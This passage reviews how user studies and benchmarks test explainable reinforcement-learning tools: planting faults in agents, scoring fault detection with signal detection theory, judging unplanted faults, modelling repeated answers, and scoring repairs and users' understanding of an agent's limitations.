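Participants who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips had better first hypotheses than those who used the query tool, ASQ-IT. The ASQ-IT users did better only when participants checked their hypotheses. During the check, four of the eight ASQ-IT users improved their score and none did worse. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users replaced the exact trigger with a broader, partly correct one. They could not request clips that would have ruled out an alternative, such as one of a car driving normally in lane 3 above another car. One of them said that even 100 more videos of the same behaviour would not help, because the task was to refute a hypothesis.

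The clip users' early lead is harder to interpret because nobody had yet used a tool on the crashing agent. Amitai and colleagues noticed that the clip users based their hypotheses on what they had seen in the first task, while three ASQ-IT users suggested causes that had never come up, such as speed. The clip users also averaged 1.8 suggestions each, against 1.25 for the ASQ-IT users, which gave them more chances to include the right one.

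Both differences could be due to chance. If the tools were equally good, a gap in the final answers at least as large as four of eight against one of five would occur more than half the time, and a gap in the first suggestions at least as large as the one observed would occur about one time in ten. The scores therefore don't establish the "clear advantage" that the paper describes for ASQ-IT. The record of how people tested and dropped their hypotheses is better evidence because it shows what the query tool let them do.

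This fault also suited its tool, because lane 2 and "above" are both options in ASQ-IT's menus, so a user could enter the trigger exactly. Users could not have entered a trigger that depended on speed, though people in an earlier usability study had asked to control the agent's speed in their queries.

### Putting errors into the training code

Developers often encounter a fault before they have a finished policy to examine, when an agent fails to learn. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that monitors signals such as rewards and actions during training and warns the developer when they look wrong. RLExplorer diagnoses the training process and does not explain individual decisions, so it is a borderline case of explainable reinforcement learning.

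The researchers took a short program that teaches an agent to balance a pole on a cart. The agent learns with two networks, a main one that chooses actions and a target one, updated less often, that keeps learning stable. They added five faults based on questions that programmers had posted on the website Stack Overflow:

- poor starting weights in both networks
- poor starting biases in both networks
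- using the target network to choose actions
- never updating the target network
- reducing random exploration too quickly

The program still ran without crashing, but the agent earned less reward. A correct answer named the root cause.

Fifteen practitioners with up to five years' experience searched the program for its five faults, first by hand for 15 minutes and then with RLExplorer for 10 minutes. They diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults by hand and 3.13 with the tool. Six found none by hand, and seven had found all five by the end.

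Participants all worked by hand first, on the same program, so they had 15 minutes of practice before they used the tool. Bouchoucha and colleagues argue that a uniform introduction and the shorter time with the tool offset this advantage, but neither measures it. A group that spent the second period without the tool would have shown how many faults people find just by continuing to look.

The researchers also marked where the faults were in the code. This saved time, but it meant that participants didn't have to find the faults themselves, so the study tested whether they could say what was wrong with a line they already knew was wrong.

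All five faults are in areas that RLExplorer checks, namely weights, biases, target network updates and exploration. In a separate test without participants, the researchers ran the tool on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, and it diagnosed 10 of their 12 faults. It missed a wrongly calculated discounted reward and a missing activation function (a standard part of a neural network layer). The study with people included neither kind of fault. If it had, participants would have had to deal with a problem that the tool didn't directly warn them about, as they would at work.

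### Choosing the faults

A planted fault should affect the outcome. The blind Space Invaders agent scored about as well as the normal one, so participants could not use the score as a clue, but it is unclear whether the flaw matters in practice. A better fault would do harm in some situations and none in others. Researchers can measure the harm by running the agent for several hundred episodes in each type of situation, and show participants recordings that end before the harm occurs.

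The fault also needs a pattern for people to find, because an explanation can reveal little about an agent that acts at random. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes a study that needed around a dozen agents and made them by mutation, which introduced randomness. Participants occasionally declined to assess one of these agents because they thought it was behaving randomly.

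A study needs more than one type of fault. In the coffee study, the same explanations raised accuracy by 24 points for one change and 53 for another, and a study with a single fault could have reported either figure as the tool's benefit.

Ideally, someone who didn't build the tool would choose the faults. The studies of Space Invaders, the coffee-making agents, ASQ-IT and RLExplorer used faults that their tools were well suited to reveal. Testing a tool on its intended use is reasonable, but the results then reflect its best case more than its usual performance. Including a fault that the tool should not help with would be a useful check. If participants improve on that one too, practice or enthusiasm is probably raising their scores.

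### Piloting for difficulty

A planted fault can show whether a tool helps only if some people miss it without the tool and some find it with the tool. The Space Invaders researchers checked for faults that were too easy by watching what each candidate did to the agent's play. This works for the most obvious faults, but people who already know the fault are poor judges of how hard it is to find. Two of the RLExplorer researchers checked the difficulty of their own faults, but six of the 15 people in the main study still found none by hand. Seven reached the maximum score with the tool, so the test could not measure differences among those seven.

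A more reliable pilot starts with more faults than the study needs. Researchers measure how much each fault lowers the agent's performance, then show recordings of the agent to people from the intended population who will not take part in the main study. Some search for the faults with the tool and others without it. The researchers drop the faults that nearly everyone finds without the tool and those that nobody finds with it. They should not select the faults with the largest gap between the two groups, because that would bias the study in the tool's favor.

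A test with ten people per group can only identify faults that are very easy or very hard to find. If five of the ten find a fault, the true share of people who would find it could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Even if 90% of people would notice a fault, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will miss it, so researchers should treat nine out of ten, as well as ten out of ten, as a warning that the fault may be too easy to find.

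Researchers can also use pilots to correct the presentation. Olson and colleagues learned from piloting that the word "counterfactual" confused people, and that participants felt overwhelmed if they could return to the videos and individual examples before the final questions. Amitai and colleagues began with free-form questions, but these were too vague for their system, and after several rounds of testing they settled on drop-down menus.

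### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers know which faults they planted, but these may not resemble the mistakes that trained agents make. Few real policies drive well until a precise trigger occurs and then steer toward a crash. Naturally occurring faults avoid this problem, but nobody knows how many there are. In Wu and colleagues' study, reviewers could confirm the unplanned faults that developers reported but could not identify those that every developer missed, so the hit rate for unplanned faults is unknown.

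Judges may also disagree about which action is best. Khanna and colleagues argue that many domains where people assess agents have no objective ground truth, since several different actions could turn out well. For real programs, the ground truth may be incomplete. RLExplorer sometimes warned about problems that the Stack Overflow posts didn't mention, and because posts rarely list every fault in the code, its developers could not calculate how many warnings were false.

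Researchers who propose new tests still tend to break agents on purpose, as in the 2026 benchmark by Rachum and colleagues and the 2025 coffee study. A practical compromise would be to collect faults that developers have already traced to a cause. For example, participants could examine a saved copy of the driving policy that mistook roundabouts for ordinary junctions. That fault arose on its own, and the developers had acted on their diagnosis of it. The answer key would still be incomplete, so researchers could score only answers about the known fault and would need reviewers to judge the rest.

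### What to tell participants

In all these studies, the participants knew that something was wrong. The Space Invaders players were told that one of two agents had a malfunction, so they could identify the faulty one by deciding that the other looked healthy. RLExplorer's users knew that the program contained numerous faults. Participants in the coffee study were asked what had caused a failure and were given the possible answers. Passengers in a self-driving car get no such notice, and a developer whose agent scores well may see no reason to look for faults.

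Warning participants about faults makes them search harder and longer, and probably makes them readier to call an odd but sound decision a fault. These studies therefore measure how well people search once they are suspicious. This is a fair way to test a debugging tool, since its users already expect faults, but it provides only weak support for a claim that passengers will notice when a car goes wrong.

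Researchers can reduce the effect by including agents without planted faults and telling participants only that some agents may have problems. They can ask whether anything is wrong before asking what it is, and offer "no fault" as an answer. To test whether people notice a fault unprompted, researchers can give participants another task, such as predicting the car's route, and record whether anyone mentions the fault. They can then explain the study's purpose afterwards.

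Instructions on how to search can matter as much as the warning. Khanna and colleagues gave all participants the same full explanation of an agent's reasoning in a StarCraft II game. Some also followed a structured review, adapted from US Army debriefings, in which they described what happened at each decision and why. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as those who had only the explanation.

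## How is fault detection scored?

A warning about faults makes people report more decisions as faulty, and some of the extra reports will be right even if nobody has become better at telling a fault from a normal decision. Researchers who count only the faults found would mistake this readiness to report for skill. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how people oversee AI, with errors in the system's output as the signals to report.

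### From counts to scores

Three more measures come from the same counts as the hit rate, $H$ (the share of faults reported), and the false alarm rate, $F$ (the share of normal steps reported):

- Precision is the share of the reported steps that are faults.
- Sensitivity, $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, measures how well the participant tells faults from normal steps.
- The response criterion, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, measures how much evidence the participant needs before reporting.

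The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.02)$ is about −2. The theory assumes that every step gives the viewer some impression that something is wrong. This impression is stronger on average for faulty steps, but its strength varies among both faulty and correct steps. The viewer reports a step when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and the criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The criterion is positive when the viewer is cautious about reporting faults and negative when the viewer reports them readily.

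Suppose two people search a recording of 200 steps that contains 10 faults. (The numbers are invented.)

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reported | 12 | 40 |
| Faults among them | 8 | 9 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate | 4/190 = 0.02 | 31/190 = 0.16 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0.60 | −0.15 |

B found one more fault than A but also raised 27 more false alarms. A therefore distinguishes faults from normal steps more reliably, even though B has the higher hit rate. B's style could still suit a developer who can check 40 decisions in a few minutes and is very worried about missing a fault. It would be a poor fit for a passenger, who might brake unnecessarily 31 times.

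These scores are coarse for a single person. Had A found seven faults rather than eight, $d'$ would have dropped to 2.6.

Precision also depends on how common the faults are. If A searched 2,000 steps containing 10 faults, with the same hit and false alarm rates, A would raise about 42 false alarms and precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.16. Precision measured in a study with many planted faults is therefore a poor guide to the share of reports that will be correct when the tool is used on an agent that seldom fails.

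A weakness of the false alarm rate is that it depends on how researchers define a step. If the simulator recorded the same drive at ten times the rate, the 10 faults would be among 2,000 steps, and A's four false alarms would give a $d'$ of 3.7 even though A did nothing differently. B's would rise to 3.4, halving the gap between them. People browsing a replay also don't judge every step. A sounder method is to cut the recording into clips of a few seconds and ask for a yes or no on each, so that the denominator counts judgements people actually made.

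Some researchers also allow "not sure" as an answer. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, leaves these answers out of $d'$. That is defensible, but a tool that prompts people to answer "not sure" on hard clips would then appear to improve their judgement. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to rate how suspicious each clip looks on a scale from 1 to 6. They can then calculate hit and false alarm rates at every cut-off on the scale and summarise them as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen clip with a fault gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, counting ties as half.

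### When a rate is 0 or 1

A participant who finds all 10 faults has a hit rate of 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. The same happens at the other end when someone raises no false alarms. Researchers use two corrections. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* adds a half to every count and one to every total:

$$H^* = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{N_{\text{faults}} + 1}, \qquad F^* = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{N_{\text{normal}} + 1}.$$

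The alternative changes only the extreme values, replacing 0 with $1/(2N)$ and 1 with $1 - 1/(2N)$. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies it to people sorting pictures into hazardous and safe scenes.

For 10 hits out of 10, the two corrections give nearly the same hit rate, 0.955 and 0.95. But the first also changes everyone else's scores, lowering A from 2.9 to 2.7 and B from 2.3 to 2.1, so a study has to apply one correction throughout and name it. $N$ must be the number of faults for the hit rate and the number of normal steps for the false alarm rate. Using 200 for both would turn a perfect hit rate into 0.9975 and add more than 1 to $d'$.

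Neither correction can supply information missing from the data. Under the second rule, a perfect hit rate contributes 1.64 to $d'$ if there were 10 faults and 1.28 if there were five, so the score of a participant who finds every fault depends partly on how many the researchers planted. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which concerns explanations in recommender systems, uses $A'$, a sensitivity measure that does not involve $z$ and needs no correction at these extremes. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. On this measure, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.92.

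### Rare faults

One step in 20 is faulty in the invented recording. A deployed agent may fail only once in many thousands of steps, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers, so training does not eliminate it.

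When targets are rare, the main change is in people's criterion for reporting them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 40–60% of trials and one with targets in 1–30%. People were much more cautious about reporting targets when they were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, and the true difference could easily be zero. The 1.80 estimate is probably too high, since small studies reported larger shifts than big ones and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

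If such a shift raised user A's criterion from 0.6 to 1.6 while $d'$ stayed at 2.9, A would find 44% of the faults instead of 80%. The hit rate from a study with 10 faults in 50 clips is therefore a poor predictor of what share of faults the same people would catch in a month of normal driving, and their $d'$ should carry over better.

Expectations alone can make people miss rare targets. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from students who sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. The students were told before each block what proportion would be cancerous, and they got no feedback during the main task. When the proportion was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Telling participants how many faults an agent has will probably influence their criterion for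 reporting a fault in the same way, so everyone in a study needs the same information.

Practice also affects how many targets people detect. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people labelled cells, 20% of which were cancerous. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the cells they received feedback on were cancerous than when a fifth were. This kind of practice makes people readier to report a target, whether or not one is present. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

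We can be less sure that rare faults make people cautious when they get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies with feedback after every trial than in those with none. They also describe classification experiments without feedback in which people became less cautious, stretching a category to include borderline cases as it became rarer. Deciding whether an odd lane change is a fault is more like classification than like looking for a weapon in a suitcase, and a developer reading through a replay isn't told whether each report was right. A study of an explanation tool should therefore measure the criterion rather than assume which way it will move.

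An explanation tool may itself shift the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with people working alone, those who received a plain recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also received an explanation had one 0.34 lower, so both groups needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those working alone. Neither $d'$ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, though each person judged only 20 sets, so a modest difference in $d'$ could have gone undetected. An explanation tool that labels decisions as doubtful could similarly raise the hit rate for faults by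 making people more willing to report them.

### Judging reports of faults that nobody planted

When participants report decisions that the researchers did not alter, somebody has to determine which of these are faults. Wu and colleagues had other practitioners judge this, but the paper doesn't report how many people judged each decision, whether they knew which tool had led participants to it, or how often they agreed.

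Judges who know that a report came from the researchers' own tool may be lenient, so they should see the decision and the situation without the tool's name, its explanation or the participant's comment. They should also see decisions that nobody reported, mixed in at random with the reported ones. Otherwise nearly every decision they see will be a fault, and a very high fault rate biases people as much as a very low one. In Epping and colleagues' data, when 90% of the cells were cancerous, students called more than half of the normal ones cancerous.

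Adding judges and taking a majority vote helps only if each judge is right more often than wrong. If a judge recognises a certain kind of fault with probability $p$, at least two of three independent judges recognise it with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. This is 0.78 for $p = 0.7$, but only 0.35 for $p = 0.4$, which is worse than a single judge. In the students' data, majority votes of seven missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did. A majority vote could similarly miss a subtle driving fault that most engineers would excuse.

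The usual agreement statistic for two judges is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the proportion of decisions on which they agree and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each used the two labels as often as they did but at random. Suppose that two judges review 33 reports. Both call 24 abnormal, both call four normal, and they split on five, with one judge alone calling three of them abnormal and the other judge alone calling two. They agree on 85%. But as both label most reports abnormal, chance would produce 68% agreement, and $\kappa$ is only 0.52. Publishing the four counts is better than publishing either summary.

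Researchers also need to choose the denominator for each rate before anyone opens the tool, which would have prevented the confusion over LangXRL's misidentification rate. One workable approach is to include only planted faults in the hit rate, count confirmed unplanned faults as correct when calculating precision, and treat a report as a false alarm only if the judges reject it. To calculate a hit rate for unplanned faults, researchers need to estimate how many there are, which they could do by having judges label a random sample of steps in advance. If the judges found six faults in 200 steps drawn from 2,000, the best estimate for the whole recording would be 60, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 130.

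Replay in a simulator can settle some of these cases without judges. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this for language-model agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock records for an imaginary shop. They restore the situation before a suspect step, swap in a different action and let the same agent continue five times. From the success rate of these runs they subtract that of five more runs with the original action, to control for the chance that a second attempt would succeed anyway. Suppose a car pulled out in front of a van. If it arrived safely in four of five replays after braking, but in only one of five after pulling out again, the gain would be 60 percentage points. This gain is an experimental estimate of the difference in action value, $Q^\pi(s,a') - Q^\pi(s,a)$, though five runs are too few to make it precise.

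Canale and Soulis prefer replay because labelling a step as "decisive" is a judgement, and a different repair may be equally valid. They cite an analysis in which always blaming the last step agreed with the labels in 67–96% of cases on existing benchmarks. However, replay can miss faults that the scene doesn't trigger. A car that ignores cyclists will arrive safely in every rerun if no cyclist is near, so researchers would have to add one to the scene before they could judge the decision sound.

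### Noticing, locating and naming

A participant who "found the fault" may have noticed that something was wrong, pointed to where it happened, or identified the cause. These need separate scores because people often manage one without the others. In the Space Invaders study, 90% of participants who saw generated images ultimately picked the flawed agent, but only 60% named its flaw.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, observed a wider gap. Forty-eight physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The advice was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, then for 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks of ten. Afterwards, six of the 48 reported that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked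 directly about changes. Yet participants classified 58% of the sounds correctly in the last block, where all the advice was wrong. Most had overruled the system repeatedly without concluding that it was broken. They would therefore be scored as noticing nothing on a questionnaire alone, but as fairly alert on a count of overruled errors.

People can also recognise a fault without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's scores for teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the scores. They caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.1. Their catch rate rose from 29% for two-point errors to 55% for four-point errors, so the result depends on the mix of errors as well as on the experts. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of those without one.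 Recognising an error had hardly any effect on whether they revised their ratings, so a study of safe use has to record actions as well as detection.

When participants miss a fault, researchers need to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether a cue was accessible to people in time, whether they detected it, and how they interpreted it. If a saliency map never marks the cyclist, the cue was not accessible. If the map marks the cyclist but participants don't look there, the display may be the problem. If they look but mistake the car's behaviour for a clever manoeuvre, they need a better explanation of why the car acted as it did. A log of what each participant opened, and a remark about each report, would usually show which of these happened.

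Researchers can score whether participants notice a fault, locate it and identify its cause by asking about each in order. The first question is "Is anything wrong with this drive?", and some drives must have no faults so that researchers can measure the false alarm rate. Participants who answer yes then mark when the fault occurred. Researchers must decide beforehand how close a mark has to be to count as correct, and even a small tolerance can make guessing easy. If a 200-step recording has 10 well-spaced faults and any mark within five steps of one counts, the accepted zones cover 110 steps, and a participant who marked a step at random would be right 55% of the time. Finally, participants write down the cause, and judges who don't know which tool each person used compare it with the answer key.

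Correctly named causes should be scored as a share of all faults, not just those located. Suppose people using one tool locate eight of 10 faults and name the cause of four, while people using another locate four and name the cause of three. The second tool scores higher as a share of located faults, 75% against 50%, but only because its users did not locate the harder ones.

### Seventy decisions from seven people

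In Wu and colleagues' driving task, seven developers had 10 chances each to find a planted fault. Treating these as 70 independent observations overstates the precision of the overall hit rate, by an amount that depends on the correlation $\rho$ between two answers by the same participant. With $m$ answers per participant, the variance of the hit rate grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the factor would be 3.7, and the 70 answers would give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The standard error of a hit rate of 87% would then be nearly 8 percentage points instead of 4. If everyone searched for the same 10 faults, answers from different participants would also be correlated, since an obvious fault is easy for all seven to find.

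A mixed-effects logistic model allows for both. For person $i$ and fault $j$ it sets

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_{ij} + u_i + v_j,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the person finds the fault, and $T_{ij}$ is 1 with the new tool and 0 with the baseline. The term $u_i$ is higher for sharper people and $v_j$ is higher for easier faults. The model treats both as draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. What remains, $\beta_1$, is the effect of the tool on the log odds of a detection.

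With $\beta_0 = 0.66$ and $\beta_1 = 1.2$, an average person's chance of detecting an average fault would rise from 66% to 87%. For someone one unit below average in $u_i$ it would rise from 42% to 70%, and for someone one unit above, from 84% to 95%. The same effect on the log odds therefore produces a gain of 29 points for one person and 11 for another, so averages of percentage points can mislead when groups differ in skill. If each person uses both tools, the model also needs a term that lets the benefit vary from person to person, or it will again understate the uncertainty.

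To account for false alarms, researchers can fit the same model to every clip that a person judged, faulty or normal. The model then predicts whether the person reported the clip, using the tool, the presence of a fault, and the interaction of the two as predictors. The coefficient for the tool shows whether it makes people more likely to report normal clips, and the interaction shows whether it helps them distinguish faulty clips from normal ones. In a probit model, which uses the normal curve in place of log odds, the interaction is the difference in $d'$ between the tools. The model also needs no corrections for rates of 0 and 1, because it pools information across participants instead of calculating a separate rate for each.

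With only seven people, however, any model's estimate of how much people vary will be very uncertain. A plot of each person's two hit rates would be at least as informative as the coefficient.

### Scoring the repair

Developers look for faults to fix them, so a repaired agent's performance is a natural score for a debugging tool. This score also avoids disputes over how to word the cause of a fault. In EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, a language model does the repairs. It receives the source code, the faulty agent and one explanation tool, which it may use as often as its budget allows. It can also run experiments and retrain the agent before it submits a fix.

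The planned faults go into the training code or the environment. One of the three environments is a six-by-six grid with large treasures worth 10, small treasures worth 1, and pits. One fault there sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure five steps away is then worth only $10 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.02$ to the agent, while a small one next to the agent is worth 0.3, so the agent goes for the small treasures instead. With the correct factor, the values would be 9.5 and 0.99. Other faults include a data-centre temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, a traffic-light controller trained on quiet traffic but used at rush hour, and rewards that an agent can collect without doing its job.

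The score places the repaired agent between the broken one and an undamaged one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}.$$

Rachum and colleagues include two comparisons. In the no-method baseline the language model works without an explanation tool. In the "cheat oracle" it gets a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair once the diagnosis is known. With invented numbers:

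| | Performance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Broken agent | 40 | 0 |
| Repaired without a tool | 70 | 0.50 |
| Repaired with the tool | 85 | 0.75 |
| Repaired by the cheat oracle | 94 | 0.90 |
| Undamaged agent | 100 | 1 |

The tool's result is its lift over the baseline, here 0.25. The main score is limited to the range 0 to 1, so an attempted repair that lowered performance to 28 would score 0, the same as no change. Rachum and colleagues therefore also plan to report the score without these limits, which in that case would be −0.2. They expect at least one tool to do worse than no tool on some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.

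EvalXRL presents a design without results and leaves the pilot to a follow-up paper, no preprint of which seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The baseline, in which the language model repairs faults without an explanation, will be the first result to check. The model can read the training code, where a discount factor of 0.3 is easy to see, and a strong model may repair such faults so well unaided that no explanation could help.

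Rachum and colleagues doubt that the results will carry over fully to people, because language models read structured text differently from the way people read pictures, and a tool that helps one may not help the other. They propose to calibrate the benchmark with about 12 people who know software engineering, using $\kappa$ to compare their verdicts with the language model's. The participants would predict agents' behavior rather than repair the agents, because repair also depends on programming skill. Until this is done, Rachum and colleagues regard EvalXRL as "a filter, not a substitute", because they think a tool that fails with a language model is unlikely to help a practitioner. That is doubtful for tools that use images or video, which might fail only because the language model reads them poorly.

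A study with people could reduce the influence of programming skill by offering participants a list of possible repairs, such as changing a reward, correcting a sensor or adding training in a certain situation. The researchers would make the repair each participant chose, retrain the agent and score it with the same formula.

Even a good score for repairing failed runs afterwards would not show that people can intervene while an agent is running. Canale and Soulis tested language models on both tasks and included successful runs to detect false alarms. One of the best models at repairing failures after a run was the weakest at preventing them during one.

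## How can a study test whether users know an agent's limitations?

To prevent failures, people have to know when they are likely, and seeing one bad decision is not enough to tell them. If a developer watches a recording in which a self-driving car cuts across a cyclist, the policy may ignore all cyclists, only those in the inner lane, or only those in heavy traffic, or it may fail in just one of a thousand such encounters. All four explanations fit the recording, but each would lead the developer to expect failures in different situations. Users know a limitation when they can distinguish the situations in which the agent fails from similar ones in which it succeeds.

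Asking users whether they agree with a statement like "the tool helped me pinpoint limitations", which Wu and colleagues used for LangXRL, cannot show whether they know the agent's limitations. Their agreement can't be checked against a correct answer, and a user who had confidently identified a limitation the agent doesn't have would have just as much reason to agree.

### Tasks with a known answer

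Gyevnar and Towers collected seven objective measures for studies of explanations. Four are for debugging, two are for teamwork, and one, time taken, is for both. They illustrate the measures with a small grid world in which the agent is a soldier protecting a farmer from skeletons. They also warn of several ways participants can do well without understanding the agent, and the way the tasks work allows a few more.

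| Measure | What participants do | How to do well without understanding the agent | Explanations that give the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict the soldier's next move, or several moves | Guess from a short list, or pick what a sensible player would do | Any that name the action |
| Goal | Choose the agent's overall goal from a list | Rule out goals that look silly | Any that state the goal or the full reward |
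| Sub-goal | Choose what the agent is doing over the next few steps, such as crossing a bridge | Pick the nearest obvious target | Any that name the current plan |
| Counterfactual change | Pick or make a change that would alter the action | Make a change so drastic that any agent would react | Counterfactuals, which display such a change |
| Time taken | Answer while a timer runs | Answer quickly and carelessly | None |
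| Task completion | Work with the agent towards a score | Be good at the task already | None, since advance notice of a move is legitimate help |
| Conflict in a team | Avoid blocking the agent or duplicating its work | Keep out of its way | None, for the same reason |

Next-action questions are easy to set, but an agent may take thousands of actions in pursuit of a goal, so correctly predicting one is weak evidence that a participant understands its overall behaviour. For goal questions, researchers write several reward functions and train an agent on each, as the goal identification study did, so they know the right answer. Some agents should be trained on strange goals, such as dying as soon as possible, or participants will reject strange answers on sight. Sub-goals are harder to score because nobody has an objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to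 label situations by hand. For a counterfactual question, researchers can run the policy to check whether a change works, but proving that it is the smallest such change takes a lot of computation.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a no-explanation condition in every study to show how well people do through guessing or bias. They suggest that in some studies this group could get a plain sentence stating the agent's next action.

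None of the seven measures tests whether users can predict when the agent will fail. A user may correctly predict that the car will pull out and still not realise that it will hit the van. The counterfactual task comes closest because it concerns the conditions behind an action, but a different action may still lead to the same outcome.

### Scoring a description of the agent

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) scored people's descriptions of an agent as well as their predictions about it. They brought 124 people with no training in AI into a lab for two-hour sessions. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and chose a target at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. Of the other three groups, one also saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing how much reward of each type the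 agent expected, and one saw both.

At each decision, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. Random guessing would have been right about 25% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the no-explanation group were right, partly because some offered only one enemy to attack. At two others, no group did better than guessing. At three more, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. No group showed signs of improving over the session.

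The agent had an odd habit of ignoring enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack. In the three situations with tanks, participants who had the reward bars predicted its choice more accurately than those without them. An average over all 14 decisions would have hidden this difference.

At the end, participants described how the agent worked. Anderson and colleagues gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer details and subtracted a few for misconceptions. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the no-explanation group (p = 0.005).

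Participants who saw the reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), but the corresponding difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The bars may account for most of the improvement, so the study doesn't prove that people need both. People who saw the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only the maps.

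A participant could earn all 100 points without naming any of the agent's weaknesses. The researchers knew of one, which they called paranoia. The agent had learned its values while still making random exploratory moves, some of which hit its own side, so it expected heavy penalties for friendly damage even when it attacked an enemy. Eight participants described this flaw, and all of them had seen the reward bars. That is unsurprising, because the bars showed the expected penalties and the agent's moves gave little sign of them. It is more revealing that only about one in eight of the participants who saw the bars mentioned the flaw.

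Participants also answered a question about when the agent is likely to make a bad choice, which comes much closer to testing whether they know its limitations. However, the mental-model score is based on their descriptions of the agent's method.

When explaining their predictions, people who saw only the reward bars mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups did. Many predicted what the bars would show next and worked out the action from that. If a display draws attention away from the situation, its users may find it harder to learn which situations are dangerous.

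### Diagnosing a failure that has already happened

The coffee-making study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether participants could diagnose an agent's failures. Pictures of what the agent had expected to see more than doubled the share of participants who diagnosed a failure correctly. Measuring only time would not have revealed this benefit, since participants averaged 3.55 minutes per scenario with the pictures and 3.68 without, a difference that was not significant.

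Every question was about a failure that participants had just watched. Someone who learns that a missing object stopped the agent may still not know whether the agent would have succeeded if the object had been one square to the left. The researchers collected a written reason with each answer but did not analyse them, though they might have shown who understood that the agents depended on a fixed layout.

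They also suggest that users who understand a policy could control the agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this. Asking participants to do so would be a good test of whether they know the agent's limitations. Participants could move one object in a kitchen where the agent is about to fail, and the researchers could then run the agent to see whether it succeeds. The counterfactual task would then be about outcomes, and researchers could score each response by the result of the run.

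### Agents with built-in weaknesses

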